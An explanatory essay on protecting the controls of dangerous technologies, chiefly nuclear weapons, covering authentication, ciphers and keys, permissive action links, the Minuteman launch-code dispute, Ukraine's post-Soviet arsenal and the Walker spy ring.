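# Keeping the Controls of Dangerous Technologies Secure Against Rivals: Codes, Espionage and Tampering

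## What control systems do and how a rival can defeat them

States use locks, codes, communication links and procedures to control their dangerous technologies. Together these form a control system, which determines whether the technology operates and on whose orders. Nuclear weapons have the longest history of such systems. Armies were stealing each other's ciphers well before nuclear weapons existed, and rivals now also target microchips, the instruments inspectors use to check treaties, and artificial intelligence (AI) models. A rival who gets into a control system may be able to disarm its owner without destroying anything, or even turn the technology against the owner.

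Real control systems are large. By some estimates, the American system for controlling nuclear weapons consists of 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Sustaining and modernizing it will cost about $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. A much smaller, invented system is enough to show how control systems fail.

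### Four attacks on a guarded device

Suppose a state keeps a device in a bunker on a remote island. The device does nothing until someone enters a six-digit code on its keypad. One officer guards the device and keeps the code in a safe, with standing instructions to open the safe only when the capital radios an order.

A rival could steal the code by having a spy photograph the slip of paper in the safe and put it back. The code would still work, so the officer would have no reason to ask for a new one. The rival would still have to reach the keypad, though, so the stolen code may be of little use until its soldiers land on the island.

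A rival can forge an order without stealing any secret if the officer who receives it has no authentication, a way to check that an order really comes from its apparent sender. The rival transmits on the capital's frequency, in the capital's usual phrasing, and a loyal officer opens the safe and enters the code.

The rival could also block an order by jamming the radio or destroying the transmitter. The device then stays idle even though nothing is wrong with the officer, the code or the device itself. Armies blocked orders long before radio. The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs recalled in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) that when Napoleon tried to call in his garrisons in 1814, the enemy seized most of the orders on the way.

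Finally, a rival can tamper with the device itself. Before it reaches the island, a technician paid by the rival changes the keypad to accept a second code as well, or to reject every code after a certain date. A secret code, a careful officer and a clear radio signal don't protect against this. Hidden changes to chips and software work the same way.

A rival can combine these attacks, for example by stealing an army's cipher and using it both to read the army's messages and to forge convincing ones. Kerckhoffs also recounts that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the French marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida.

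Computer security specialists sort failures by the property that the attacker breaks. The U.S. Code defines three such properties in *§ 3552. Definitions*. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure". Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and it includes authenticity. Availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". Stealing the code breaks confidentiality, and jamming the radio breaks availability. A forged order breaks integrity because it is not authentic, even though nobody has modified a genuine message. Altering a keypad breaks the integrity of the equipment, and it can also break the other two properties. The keypad may ignore the right code, which makes it unavailable to its owner, or secretly transmit the code, which breaks confidentiality.

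Sorting the failures matters because a remedy for one is often useless against another. A better safe does not stop a forged order. Encrypting radio traffic hides the capital's orders, but a rival can jam a message without understanding it.

The people who give orders also depend on information, which a rival can forge instead of the orders themselves. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, warn that attackers using AI could disrupt either the orders or the data from warning sensors, which would confuse leaders and slow their reactions. One American precaution is to base warnings of attack on two independent sources that work by different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites. A rival would then have to falsify the data from both sources so that they agree.

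### Accidents and opponents

If the island device also contained a part that melted in a fire and permanently cut off the power, that part would be a safety mechanism, which guards against accidents. The keypad is a security mechanism, which guards against an intelligent opponent. Engineers often build both into the same few inches of equipment, and they are easy to confuse.

Designers can reveal more about a safeguard against accidents than about one against rivals. Some American warheads have safety switches that close only on receiving a particular pattern of signals, which engineers chose because a lightning strike or a short circuit would almost never produce it by chance. The pattern is usually unclassified, because publishing it doesn't make such an accident more likely. The code to the keypad has to stay secret, because anyone who learned it could enter it.

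Failure probabilities are a better guide to accidents than to sabotage. American designers have worked to a rule that, in a crash or a fire, the chance of faulty components causing a nuclear explosion must stay below one in a million. That figure is useful when the circumstances arise by chance, but an opponent looks for the one circumstance in a million and brings it about deliberately. A device can therefore have an excellent safety record and still have no defence against a saboteur with the drawings. Conversely, a lock with an unguessable code gives no protection in a fire if the heat fuses two wires behind it.

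### Always and never

The owner of the island device wants it always to work when the capital properly orders it to, and never to work otherwise. American officials impose this "always/never" requirement on the nuclear control system. According to Cortino and Murphy, operators must be able to carry out the president's order in any conditions, and no weapon may launch or detonate by accident or without presidential authority. "Never" therefore covers both safety and security.

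Meeting one of these demands makes the other harder to meet. Suppose the government worries that the rival will jam the radio, so it tells the officer to decide whether to use the device if contact with the capital is lost. Jamming can no longer disarm the state, but an officer who panics or turns traitor could set the device off, and so could anyone who captures the bunker and opens the safe. Suppose instead that the government moves the code to the capital and requires three ministers to agree before anyone transmits it. A thief who opens the safe on the island won't find the code, but a rival can now disable the device by jamming the radio or killing one of the ministers.

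Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, describes the same two cases in real arsenals. Leaders who delegate the use of nuclear weapons in advance can respond faster but have fewer layers of authorization, while adding oversight slows the response and leaves the arsenal more vulnerable to a first strike. Every state must at some point give soldiers the ability to use the weapons, since soldiers and not presidents deliver them, and can choose only when to do so. Arceneaux argues that states that wait until late in a crisis are the best protected against accidental and unauthorized use, but must accept that an enemy might strike before they can respond.

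President Eisenhower authorized the US armed forces to use nuclear weapons, in specified circumstances, when there was no time for a presidential decision. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), report that up to seven senior commanders held some authority of this kind between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Whether any commander holds it today is not public. They also point out that because the arrangement exists for the case in which every link to the president has failed, the commander must already have whatever a legitimate launch order requires. The commander can therefore make an unauthorized order look authorized to everyone further down the chain. No lock or code can prevent this without defeating the purpose of the arrangement, so preventing it depends on the commander's integrity.

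Feaver and Geers seem right that many measures against one of these threats worsen the other, but some do not. For example, a second radio transmitter that applies the same checks to its messages as the first makes orders harder to block without making them much easier to forge. Still, a rival can exploit the conflict where it exists. An owner who suspects a theft, rightly or wrongly, will tend to add checks and withdraw codes from the field, and each such step makes it easier for a rival to keep the device from being used.

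### Ciphers and shared keys

So far the officer cannot reliably tell the capital's orders from imitations, and the rival can hear everything sent by radio. Cryptography addresses both problems.

A cipher is a method for turning a readable message into an unreadable one and back, and the key is the secret setting on which the result depends. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the American mathematician Claude Shannon pictured a cipher as a machine with controls. Letters go in, different letters come out, and the position of the controls is the key. In his basic scheme, the key is sent first, by a route the enemy supposedly cannot tap, such as a messenger. The sender can then transmit enciphered messages by radio, where anyone may hear them, and the receiver uses the key to decipher them. It is called a shared key because both ends hold it.

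For example, if you move each letter three places along the alphabet, HOLD becomes KROG. The method is "shift the letters" and the key is "three". There are only 25 useful keys, so an eavesdropper can try them all. If the key can be any rearrangement of the alphabet, there are roughly 4 followed by 26 zeros possible keys, far too many to try. The cipher is still weak because letters in English follow strong patterns. Shannon observed that about 50 letters of intercepted text are usually enough to leave only one plausible message. He also proved that perfect secrecy, in which an intercepted message gives the enemy no information about its content, is possible but requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. The messenger therefore has to deliver key material as fast as the radio operator uses it. Most practical ciphers use short keys and depend on the enormous labour of finding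 the right one.

A shared key can also expose forgeries. The capital uses the key to compute a short tag from the order's text and sends the tag with the order. The officer repeats the calculation, and if the tags differ, the order was forged or altered on the way. Numbering the orders lets the officer reject a genuine one that a rival has recorded and sent again later.

A bad cipher can lock out the people meant to read a message and still be broken by someone without the key. Kerckhoffs tells of a Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war when an enciphered dispatch from a military attaché reached the French war ministry while the head of its cipher office was away. Nobody present knew the key, so the minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try to decipher the dispatch without it. Within hours, the minister had a translation.

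### Why keys are the prize for spies

Kerckhoffs concluded that the French army was keeping the wrong things secret. Its codes depended on dictionaries, tables and apparatus issued to many officers, and the army risked losing these whenever one of those officers went into battle, even if nobody was corrupt. So he required that a military cipher not need secrecy and that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. He wanted the war ministry to adopt only a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

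This became Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers can still keep the rest secret, as states do with the designs of their nuclear locks, but they should not rely on that secrecy. Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but "in the long run realistic", since one must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

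One reason for the principle is that a code is easier to replace than a device. If the security of the keypad on the island depends on nobody knowing how it works, a state whose rival finds out must redesign and replace every keypad of that type, whereas a state whose rival learns the code only has to change the code. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, argues more generally that every secret is a point where a system may fail, so designers should have few secrets and make them easy to replace.

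By the same reasoning, a spy's best target is the key. Shannon noted that in a system built on the principle, the key is the only thing the legitimate receiver knows that the enemy does not. It may be just a few digits on a slip of paper, but it is worth far more to a spy than the manuals and blueprints. The natural defence is to replace the key, or rekey, and Gantmann and Akhawe observe in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget that he asked for changeable keys as well. Kerckhoffs himself was wary of relying on this, because he thought an army in the middle of a long campaign could not count on changing its keys whenever it wished. The owner of a copied key also has no sign that a change is due.

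A digital signature reduces the number of places where a spy could steal the means to forge an order. It uses a pair of mathematically related keys. The capital keeps the private key and uses it to compute a signature from the text of an order. The officer holds the public key, which can check a signature but cannot, in practice, produce one. A spy who empties the officer's safe therefore learns nothing that helps to forge an order, whereas a shared key stolen from the same safe would let the spy forge one.

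Signatures make messages longer, which is a problem when military radio is very slow. The extremely low frequency signals that reach deeply submerged submarines carry about one bit a minute, so a common modern signature of 512 bits would take more than eight hours to arrive. Signing these messages would strengthen "never" at the expense of "always". Signatures also don't protect against jamming. And a rival can defeat them without stealing a secret, by quietly replacing the public key in the officer's equipment with its own, so that the equipment accepts the rival's orders and rejects the capital's.

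A state that relies on such a system against a capable rival has to ask whether it can protect its codes, given that somebody always has to hold them and a copy leaves no trace. It also has to ask whether it can detect tampering in equipment that other people built, carried and repaired, and whether either protection will last when the rival has much the same skills and machines.

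## How codes lock a nuclear weapon

Around 1960, American inspectors touring NATO airfields in Germany and Turkey found aircraft on the runway loaded with American nuclear bombs that were ready for use, with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpit. The only visible sign of American control was an eighteen-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield told the inspectors that he would shoot the pilot if he suddenly tried to take off, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

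On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for every nuclear weapon that the United States had placed, or would place, with NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held it. Such a lock, now called a permissive action link (PAL), sits inside the weapon and keeps anyone from arming it without the right code. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order, National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM-160), and the advice Kennedy had received a week earlier from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

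Wiesner listed four aims for a lock, in order of increasing technical difficulty: to stop a single deranged person, to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent American or allied forces from using the weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, and to make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it. He thought the available equipment would probably stop deranged individuals and would deter unauthorized use by the troops holding the weapons. It could not guarantee that a seized weapon would be useless. That would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, which needed more research.

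He also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If headquarters gave it to the American custodian in the field, the weapon would be as ready and as loosely controlled as it had been without a lock.

Many officers disliked the idea. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that they resented the suggestion that American troops could not be trusted and feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. In *When your security is too secure*, Bellovin (2025) adds that senior generals also distrusted Kennedy, whom they thought too young and too liberal. They accepted the locks because they could then put short-range weapons close to the West German border, where Soviet troops might overrun them, without giving the Soviets weapons they could fire.

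Installation took far longer than planned. Wiesner estimated that the widest programme, which Kennedy chose, would be complete in August 1964. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the American Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs, and Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's permission. In 1974, during an armed quarrel between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the US secretary of defense learned that many short-range weapons still had no PALs. The armed forces took two more years to finish installing them.

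### From three digits to twelve

The earliest locks were mechanical, with three-digit combinations. Later ones had four digits, so that two people could each know half the code and neither could open the lock alone. This is called split knowledge. Engineers then moved to electromechanical switches. Category A PALs, for missiles, took a four-digit number (five in some accounts) from a portable unit that the crew plugged into the weapon. Category B PALs, for bombs, also worked from the aircraft's cockpit, and crews could use them to check a code, relock the weapon or change its code. Later Category B models limited the number of wrong tries.

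Category C, which may only be a late form of Category B, lengthened the code to six digits. Category D kept six digits but accepted several different codes, so commanders could unlock one group of weapons with a single transmission and leave the rest locked. They could also give crews a training code that produced a realistic response without unlocking anything, or use other codes to disable a weapon. Category F takes twelve digits and is at least partly electronic. According to Bellovin, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

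### Guessing and bypassing

A code of *d* digits has 10^*d* possible values. If the owner picks one at random and a thief who knows nothing about it tries *t* different values, the thief's chance of finding it is *t*/10^*d*. The number of tries that real PALs allow is not public, but if it were ten, the thief's chance would be 10/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000, for a six-digit code and 1 in 100 billion for a twelve-digit code.

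Much of a code lock's security comes from limiting the number of tries. At ten seconds a try, someone left alone with a three-digit lock and no limit could try all 1,000 combinations in under three hours. A six-digit lock would take almost four months, which is still little protection if nobody is coming to recover the weapon.

The formula also assumes that the thief knows none of the digits, but under split knowledge an officer holds half of them. An officer who knows two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left, so ten tries would succeed one time in ten. With half of a twelve-digit code, the officer's chance would be 1 in 100,000. Long codes are therefore useful against dishonest insiders, even where six digits would be plenty against a stranger. A lock that accepts several arming codes is easier to guess, with five valid codes giving roughly five times the chance.

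Limiting the number of tries lets a saboteur who cannot arm a weapon still put it out of action. Entering too many wrong codes permanently disables a modern American weapon, which must then go back to the factory.

At odds of 1 in 100,000, a thief would need to steal a very large number of bombs to expect to unlock one by guessing. Designers therefore worried more that somebody would bypass the lock, which extra digits do not prevent. Bellovin quotes one designer's view that a bypass should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". In 1961 scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory gave up on the idea of an indestructible lock and tried to make the weapon useless if anyone tampered with its PAL. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and designers later built it into Categories D and F.

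Published assessments express high confidence in these locks. In 1987, Peter Feaver and Peter Stein reported a belief that even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate it without the code. Bellovin thinks that bypassing the early PALs was possible but difficult, and that bypassing a Category F PAL appears to be impossible. Admiral Gerald Miller was more cautious in 1976, telling Congress only that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation, although he was speaking about an older generation of locks.

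It is hard to know how far to trust the stronger claim. The designs are secret, so most of the people who can judge them either built them or work for the same government. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, ended his research still not knowing "anything definite" about how PALs work. Outsiders can say that the designers understood the right problem and worked on it for decades, but cannot confirm that they solved it.

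### Three codes that do different jobs

A PAL code unlocks the bomb or warhead. The missile or aircraft that carries the weapon may have a separate lock, called a use control system. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that a lock on a missile no longer protects the warhead once somebody removes the warhead from the missile, whereas a PAL stays with the warhead. An authentication code proves that an order is genuine but does not unlock anything.

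All three can matter in one launch. Crews of B-1 bombers on nuclear alert unlocked the PALs before take-off, but they still could not use the weapons until they received an authorization code in the air. Minuteman missiles are American intercontinental missiles kept in underground silos. According to the National Park Service, the two officers on duty in a Minuteman control centre checked that an order was authentic before they opened the safe that held their launch keys. They also had to enable the missile, which made it ready to accept a launch command. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling to cocking a pistol. The crews launch the missile in a separate step, by turning their keys.

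An American president carries a card of authentication codes. Jimmy Carter's card once went to the dry cleaner's, and FBI agents accidentally took Ronald Reagan's after he was shot. Someone who found either card might have used it to help pass off a false order as the president's, but could not have used it to arm a bomb.

### The eight zeros

These distinctions help clarify a long dispute over whether the code for launching Minuteman missiles was once 00000000. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said in 2004 that it was, and that the Air Force had chosen the zeros because it worried more about launch delays than about unauthorized launches. When Congress asked, the military replied that eight zeros had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

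Blair (2015) answered with documents. A Minuteman manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight number wheels that normally stood at 00000000. That alone proves little, because a combination lock can rest at zero when nobody is using it. The launch checklist is better evidence, because it had a step for turning a switch on the panel but none for entering a code. The March 1978 edition included a step for entering a code.

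According to the official history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, the command made the change because it wanted to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. To make that safe, it decided in 1977 to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the launch control centre (LCC). From then on, the code arrived with the launch order.

So Blair was right that before 1977 a crew already had everything it needed to enable its missiles. It is less clear whether the missiles actually received eight zeros. According to the manual, turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel, so the equipment may have stored some other number and released it while the wheels were set to zero. The Air Force's denial could then be literally true, but it would not refute Blair's main point, because a code that the crew can release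 by turning a switch does not restrain the crew.

Blair's charge that the Air Force had flouted the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 order is weaker. That order, NSAM-160, dealt with weapons in NATO commands, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense was still putting off a decision about Minuteman until a feasibility report was ready (*Permissive link for Minuteman*, 1963). Bellovin objected in 2004 that Blair had confused PALs with use control systems. PALs were meant for the physical capture of weapons, he wrote, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. He is right about the terms, but this does not clear the Air Force, and he was not surprised by the zeros himself.

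Bellovin and Blair also disagree about why real codes replaced the zeros. Bellovin credits Blair's warning to Congress, while Blair attributes the change to the plan to let officers sleep. The official history supports Blair, though pressure from Congress may have helped.

### Forces that rely on people

Until 1977, then, the main safeguard against an unauthorized launch by a Minuteman crew was procedure, above all the rule that two people had to be present and watch each other. Other forces chose to depend on procedure. American submarines carried missiles without PALs because nobody was likely to capture a submarine at sea and no foreign troops had custody of its weapons. Radio contact with a submerged boat is also unreliable, so a code sent from shore might never arrive. A launch instead required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. By 1997 the Navy had added a use control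 system to the launching equipment, but not to the warheads.

In 1971 the Soviet Union turned down an American offer of lock technology, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people". The watchers came from the armed forces, the KGB and the Communist Party's political staff. This system can catch a disloyal officer as long as the watchers still answer to the same state. By 1991 the Soviet Union also had coded locks on some of its weapons.

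### A code without a weapon, and a weapon without a code

A stolen PAL code is of little use to a rival who cannot reach the weapon. The code for a bomb in West Germany would have been very useful to someone who already had the bomb, such as an invading army or mutinous soldiers of the host country. A stolen cipher key is useful even from a distance, because the thief can pick up the encrypted messages by radio.

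A stolen lock code can also go out of date before the thief reaches the weapon. According to SpaceWar, staff at one American missile base download six types of new code from Strategic Command, copy them to portable media and take them to the field, where crews load them into their consoles. A spy would have to steal the new code after every change and get it to whoever was going to seize the missile.

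Ukraine had the opposite problem of holding weapons without the codes. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Budjeryn (2022), in *Non-Proliferation and State Succession*, counts 176 intercontinental missiles with 1,240 warheads, 44 bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles, and some 2,600 tactical weapons. The tactical weapons went to Russia by mid-1992. Authority to launch the remaining weapons lay with the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, and Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the commander of the joint forces that succeeded the Soviet ones. They were supposed to decide jointly with the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan over a special telephone link.

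Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, feared that Moscow might launch missiles from Ukraine and leave Ukrainians to suffer the retaliation. Sinovets and Budjeryn (2017), in *Interpreting the Bomb*, describe his attempts to get a way to block a launch. In April 1992 the head of Khartron, a Ukrainian firm that designed missile guidance systems, told him that nobody could build a "blocking button" into the control system without Russia's consent. By September Kravchuk had a procedure for exchanging codes with General Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile forces in Ukraine, but it seems to have involved no technical barrier. It depended on Mikhtyuk consulting him after an order came from Moscow, so Ukraine, which could not fire the missiles itself, could not be sure of stopping Russia from firing them.

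Estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain control are all fairly short, ranging from 6 to 18 months. Sinovets and Budjeryn give that full range, citing studies from 1993. In TIME, senior Russian officers estimated that deciphering the codes would take six months to a year, and said that Ukraine was most interested in its cruise missiles and bombs. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts who estimated that breaking the codes and gaining complete operational control would take 12 to 18 months.

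These figures should be treated with some caution. They refer to different tasks, such as deciphering a code, taking over a few hundred cruise missiles or running a whole missile force. The Russian officers also had a motive to alarm Washington, which was pressing Ukraine to disarm. Sinovets and Budjeryn similarly caution that reports of Ukrainians interfering with the control system in 1993 are hard to corroborate and hard to distinguish from Russian attempts to raise the alarm. Ukraine also never made a serious attempt to take independent control, if its former leaders are telling the truth. Kravchuk denied that his government had seriously considered it, and the chief of the general staff, Anatoliy Lopata, said that nobody had asked his officers to prepare options for it.

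Still, months rather than decades is plausible, because Ukraine had advantages that a thief with a stolen bomb would lack. It had built the SS-24s, the newer of its two types of intercontinental missile. A firm in Kharkiv had made hardware for controlling Soviet missiles, including the devices that blocked unauthorized access. According to the Belfer Center, many missile units in Ukraine, including units with custody of warheads, had sworn allegiance to Ukraine by mid-1993. The locks on the cruise missiles may also have been weak. Blair, who also studied Soviet nuclear control, called them "just gimmicks designed to buy time".

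A lock that only delays unauthorized use is enough if the owner can send troops to recover the weapon within hours or days, but not against a state that has the weapon, the engineers and no deadline. But Ukraine does not show whether the American claims about Category D and F PALs are true, because the locks there were Soviet and nobody is known to have defeated them.

Control of the codes would not have given Ukraine a lasting deterrent. The SS-24s had a minimum range of 2,700 kilometres, so they could not hit targets in European Russia. The older SS-19s had been tested at ranges of about 1,000 kilometres, roughly the distance to Moscow, but they used toxic fuel and were due to be retired in 1998. The warheads would wear out within five to ten years, and Ukraine had no plant to make new ones. In 1993 its space agency estimated that a new guidance and control system for the SS-24s, a uranium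 enrichment plant and a warhead factory would cost $3 billion in total.

Yet the locked weapons were useful in negotiations. The Los Angeles Times' *Ukraine Warheads Risk Catastrophe, Russian Says* reported that in October 1993 Kravchuk was still insisting on keeping the 46 SS-24s and offered to have their launch codes removed. Three months later he agreed with the American and Russian presidents to give up all the remaining warheads. In return, Ukraine received loosely worded security assurances and a promise of full compensation for the warheads' nuclear material, which was valuable whether or not Ukraine could have detonated them.

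## What happens when a spy steals the keys

In October 1967 John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer who was short of money, photocopied a document at the Atlantic submarine force's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. The next day he drove to Washington, walked into the Soviet embassy and offered to spy. According to Naval History's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), the document he brought listed the next month's settings for the KL-47, an American cipher machine. The KGB already had some papers from the National Security Agency (NSA), which was responsible for American communications security, and its officers compared the markings to confirm that Walker's list was genuine.

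Walker sold Navy keys until he retired in 1976, and then sold keys that his friend Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman, copied for him. His brother and his son later supplied other documents. The FBI arrested him in May 1985 because his former wife had reported him the previous November, not because an audit or counterintelligence inquiry had found him. The agent who interviewed her noticed that she was drinking and recommended no action. The FBI pursued the case only because a supervisor came across the report in a routine check of inactive files.

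### A machine, a key and a recording

To read the Navy's messages, the Soviet Union needed recordings of the enciphered radio traffic, a copy of the machine that enciphered it, and that day's key. It could record the traffic itself, using ships and listening posts. The most widely used American machine was the KW-7, which enciphered teletype messages. The Crypto Museum explains that operators of the original version set the key each day by plugging wires into a board according to a printed list.

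Walker delivered his first KW-7 key list in early January 1968. Later that month North Korea seized an American spy ship, the USS Pueblo, in international waters, capturing a KW-7 and its manuals. The historian Mitchell Lerner found that within two days an aircraft left North Korea for Moscow with almost 800 pounds of cargo, presumably from the ship. The KGB also sent experts to the port where the Pueblo was held, and American intelligence detected an enormous fax to Moscow, which probably contained the manuals.

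From then on, Soviet technicians could set a KW-7 to a given day's key, feed in a message they had recorded that day and print the decrypted text without any codebreaking. They did not need to capture a KL-47, because the KGB gave Walker a device that read the wiring of its rotors.

Keys were also far easier to smuggle than messages. Walker received hundreds of messages on every watch, and he estimated that photographing even 20 of them each time would have taken over 100 rolls of film in six months. A key list took up very little film and let the Soviets read every message they had recorded on that network while the keys were in force.

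Expired keys were still useful because they could decrypt old recordings of coded messages. Walker claimed he sold mostly old key lists, which the Navy guarded less carefully, and that the KGB advised him to stay away from future ones. According to Naval History, few people probably believe him. If he was telling the truth, the Soviets learned a great deal about how the Navy worked but could seldom track its ships day to day.

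### "Having the machines was not enough"

The Navy knew that the Soviets had the KW-7. A U.S. Naval Institute article on the spies of the 1980s lists several other losses, including 30 machines in Vietnam and technical details that an Army warrant officer, Joseph Helmich, began selling in 1963. The armed forces assumed that these losses did not matter as long as the Soviets lacked the key lists. A retired senior communications officer explained that "having the machines was not enough" because Soviet computers were too slow to decrypt messages without the keys.

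This followed Kerckhoffs's principle, and as a judgement about the machines it was probably right. *History TSEC/KL-7* (Rijmenants, 2025) describes a related machine, the KL-7, whose designers meant it to withstand any codebreaking attack even if an enemy knew all its technical details. But once the Soviets had the machines, the key lists were the Navy's only protection. NSA eventually told the armed forces to stop sending their most secret messages through the KW-7. They refused because they did not believe its replacement would arrive on time. They also balked at sharing the cost of newer machines.

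In 2005 an Army major, Laura Heath, wrote a master's thesis on how the Navy had protected the keys to its Fleet Broadcasting System, which carried operational orders to ships at sea. She concluded that the system's design made it "effectively impossible" to detect or stop a disloyal insider. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reproduces her abstract, in which she wrote that far too many people had access to the keys and that responsibility for security was spread across so many organizations that gaps opened between them. The audits could not have caught Walker "even in theory". A spy can photograph key lists and leave them in the safe, so an auditor who counts them will find none missing.

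The Navy made this worse by keeping several months of key lists for the fleet on supply ships, because its ships spend months away from port. Walker served on one of these supply ships, the Niagara Falls, and Whitworth later held the same post.

Several former Navy radiomen and technicians dismissed Heath's work in comments on an earlier post by Schneier (2005). They said the fleet broadcast used a machine called the KW-37, while the KW-7 carried two-way traffic. They appear to be right about the machines, but Walker also sold keys for the KW-37, as one of them conceded, so the mistake barely weakens her argument about custody.

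Her claim that nobody could have stopped an insider seems too strong, since she also found the Navy's checks on its personnel cursory and often late. Walker got past one check by forging the renewal of his security clearance with a rubber stamp from a local shop. Robert Gates, a former deputy director of the CIA, complained that investigators asked people searching questions about their morals but thought it too intrusive to ask about their bank accounts. Walker's wife had noticed that the family's money troubles suddenly ended, and an investigator who looked at his finances might have noticed too.

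### Signs that two navies explained away

From the early 1970s Richard Haver, an analyst in US naval intelligence, occasionally saw signs that the Soviets knew things they should not have. Soviet ships turned up in the right place to watch American exercises and weapons tests. Haver sometimes wondered privately whether the Navy's communications were secure, but he had no proof. Investigators of suspected leaks usually blamed careless talk or patterns in the Navy's behaviour that a good analyst could have spotted.

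The German navy had made much the same mistake in the Second World War. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997) compares the two. Ultra was the Allied codeword for intelligence from German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, whose keys the Germans changed frequently. Polish codebreakers gave the British an Enigma and instructions for attacking it in 1939, and the British later captured more equipment and some key settings from German vessels. By the spring of 1941 they were reading valuable naval messages, which they used to steer convoys away from German submarines. Unlike the Soviets with Walker, the British had to work out most of the keys themselves.

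Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, became suspicious in late 1941. His codebreakers were reading British messages and telling him where the convoys would be, yet his submarines kept missing them. The head of naval intelligence repeatedly assured him that nobody could break Enigma, and the Germans hunted for spies instead. A longer version of Smith's article, also from the U.S. Naval Institute, says that a new U-boat key stopped the British from reading U-boat messages for ten months in 1942, but the Germans seem to have introduced it as a routine improvement. When the war ended, Dönitz still did not know that the British had broken Enigma.

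Smith gives several reasons why both navies went on trusting their ciphers. In each case the organization that investigated the suspicions, or had the most say in them, was also responsible for the ciphers. Replacing a cipher system across a whole navy would have been enormously expensive. There were also always other explanations, and the Germans could blame radar, aircraft or agents in French ports. Smith thinks the most important reason may have been that both navies believed their ciphers were secure because they wanted to. He may be right, but the evidence was weaker at the time than it looks in hindsight, partly because the people reading the messages deliberately weakened it.

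The British told only a handful of senior naval officers about Ultra and required a plausible cover story for any operation based on it. A cover story can keep even a fair-minded enemy officer from realizing that his messages are being read, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the officer thinks the odds are 1,000 to 1 against his messages being read. He then sees ten unrelated pieces of bad luck, each twice as likely if they are being read. Ten doublings make a factor of 1,024, so the odds fall to about even. But if cover stories lower the factor for each piece of bad luck from 2 to 1.1, the odds after all ten are still about 385 to 1 against.

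This caution means that a state cannot use everything it learns. If the British had sunk too many U-boats at secret refuelling points, the Germans might have changed their keys, and the British would have lost much more than they gained. The KGB also told very few people about Walker. Vitaly Yurchenko, a senior officer, learned about the spy only when the KGB needed him to investigate how the Americans had caught Walker. A state that gains access to a rival's nuclear controls faces the same choice, with far more at stake.

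A navy can still discover in time that an enemy is reading its messages. In June 1943 the British worked out that the Germans were reading their convoy messages and changed the cipher, which ended the leak for the rest of the war.

### How much damage the keys did

A month after Walker's arrest, the head of the US Navy, Admiral James Watkins, said the problem was under control and the Navy could "leave it in the dust behind us". Yurchenko, who defected to the United States that summer, then told the FBI that Walker's material had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages. That would be about 160 a day for 17 years. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, concluded that Walker had brought the Soviet Union significant gains in naval warfare, and the prosecutor in Whitworth's trial thought the ring had "probably altered the strategic balance". "We knew everything!" Solomatin later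 boasted, according to Station HYPO, a history blog.

Most of these people had something to gain from a large estimate. Solomatin's career had benefited from recruiting Walker, and the prosecutor wanted a conviction. Yurchenko had only heard the figure in briefings, and he returned to the Soviet Union after three months. Smith thinks Yurchenko's figure is too low if it counts the messages the Soviets could have read, but that many messages were months old by the time the Soviets deciphered them and so had little tactical value. In his view, the ring did more harm by showing the Soviet navy how far behind it was and what the next generation of American weapons would be able to do.

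The evidence for the thefts is much firmer. The FBI recovered 127 classified documents from a package Walker had left for the KGB in May 1985. According to Judge Boochever's ruling on Whitworth's appeal, a jury convicted Whitworth on twelve counts after prosecutors accused him of selling Navy cryptographic material through Walker between 1975 and 1984. But nobody has published a list of the messages the Soviets read, and it is hard to connect a particular American failure with a particular key.

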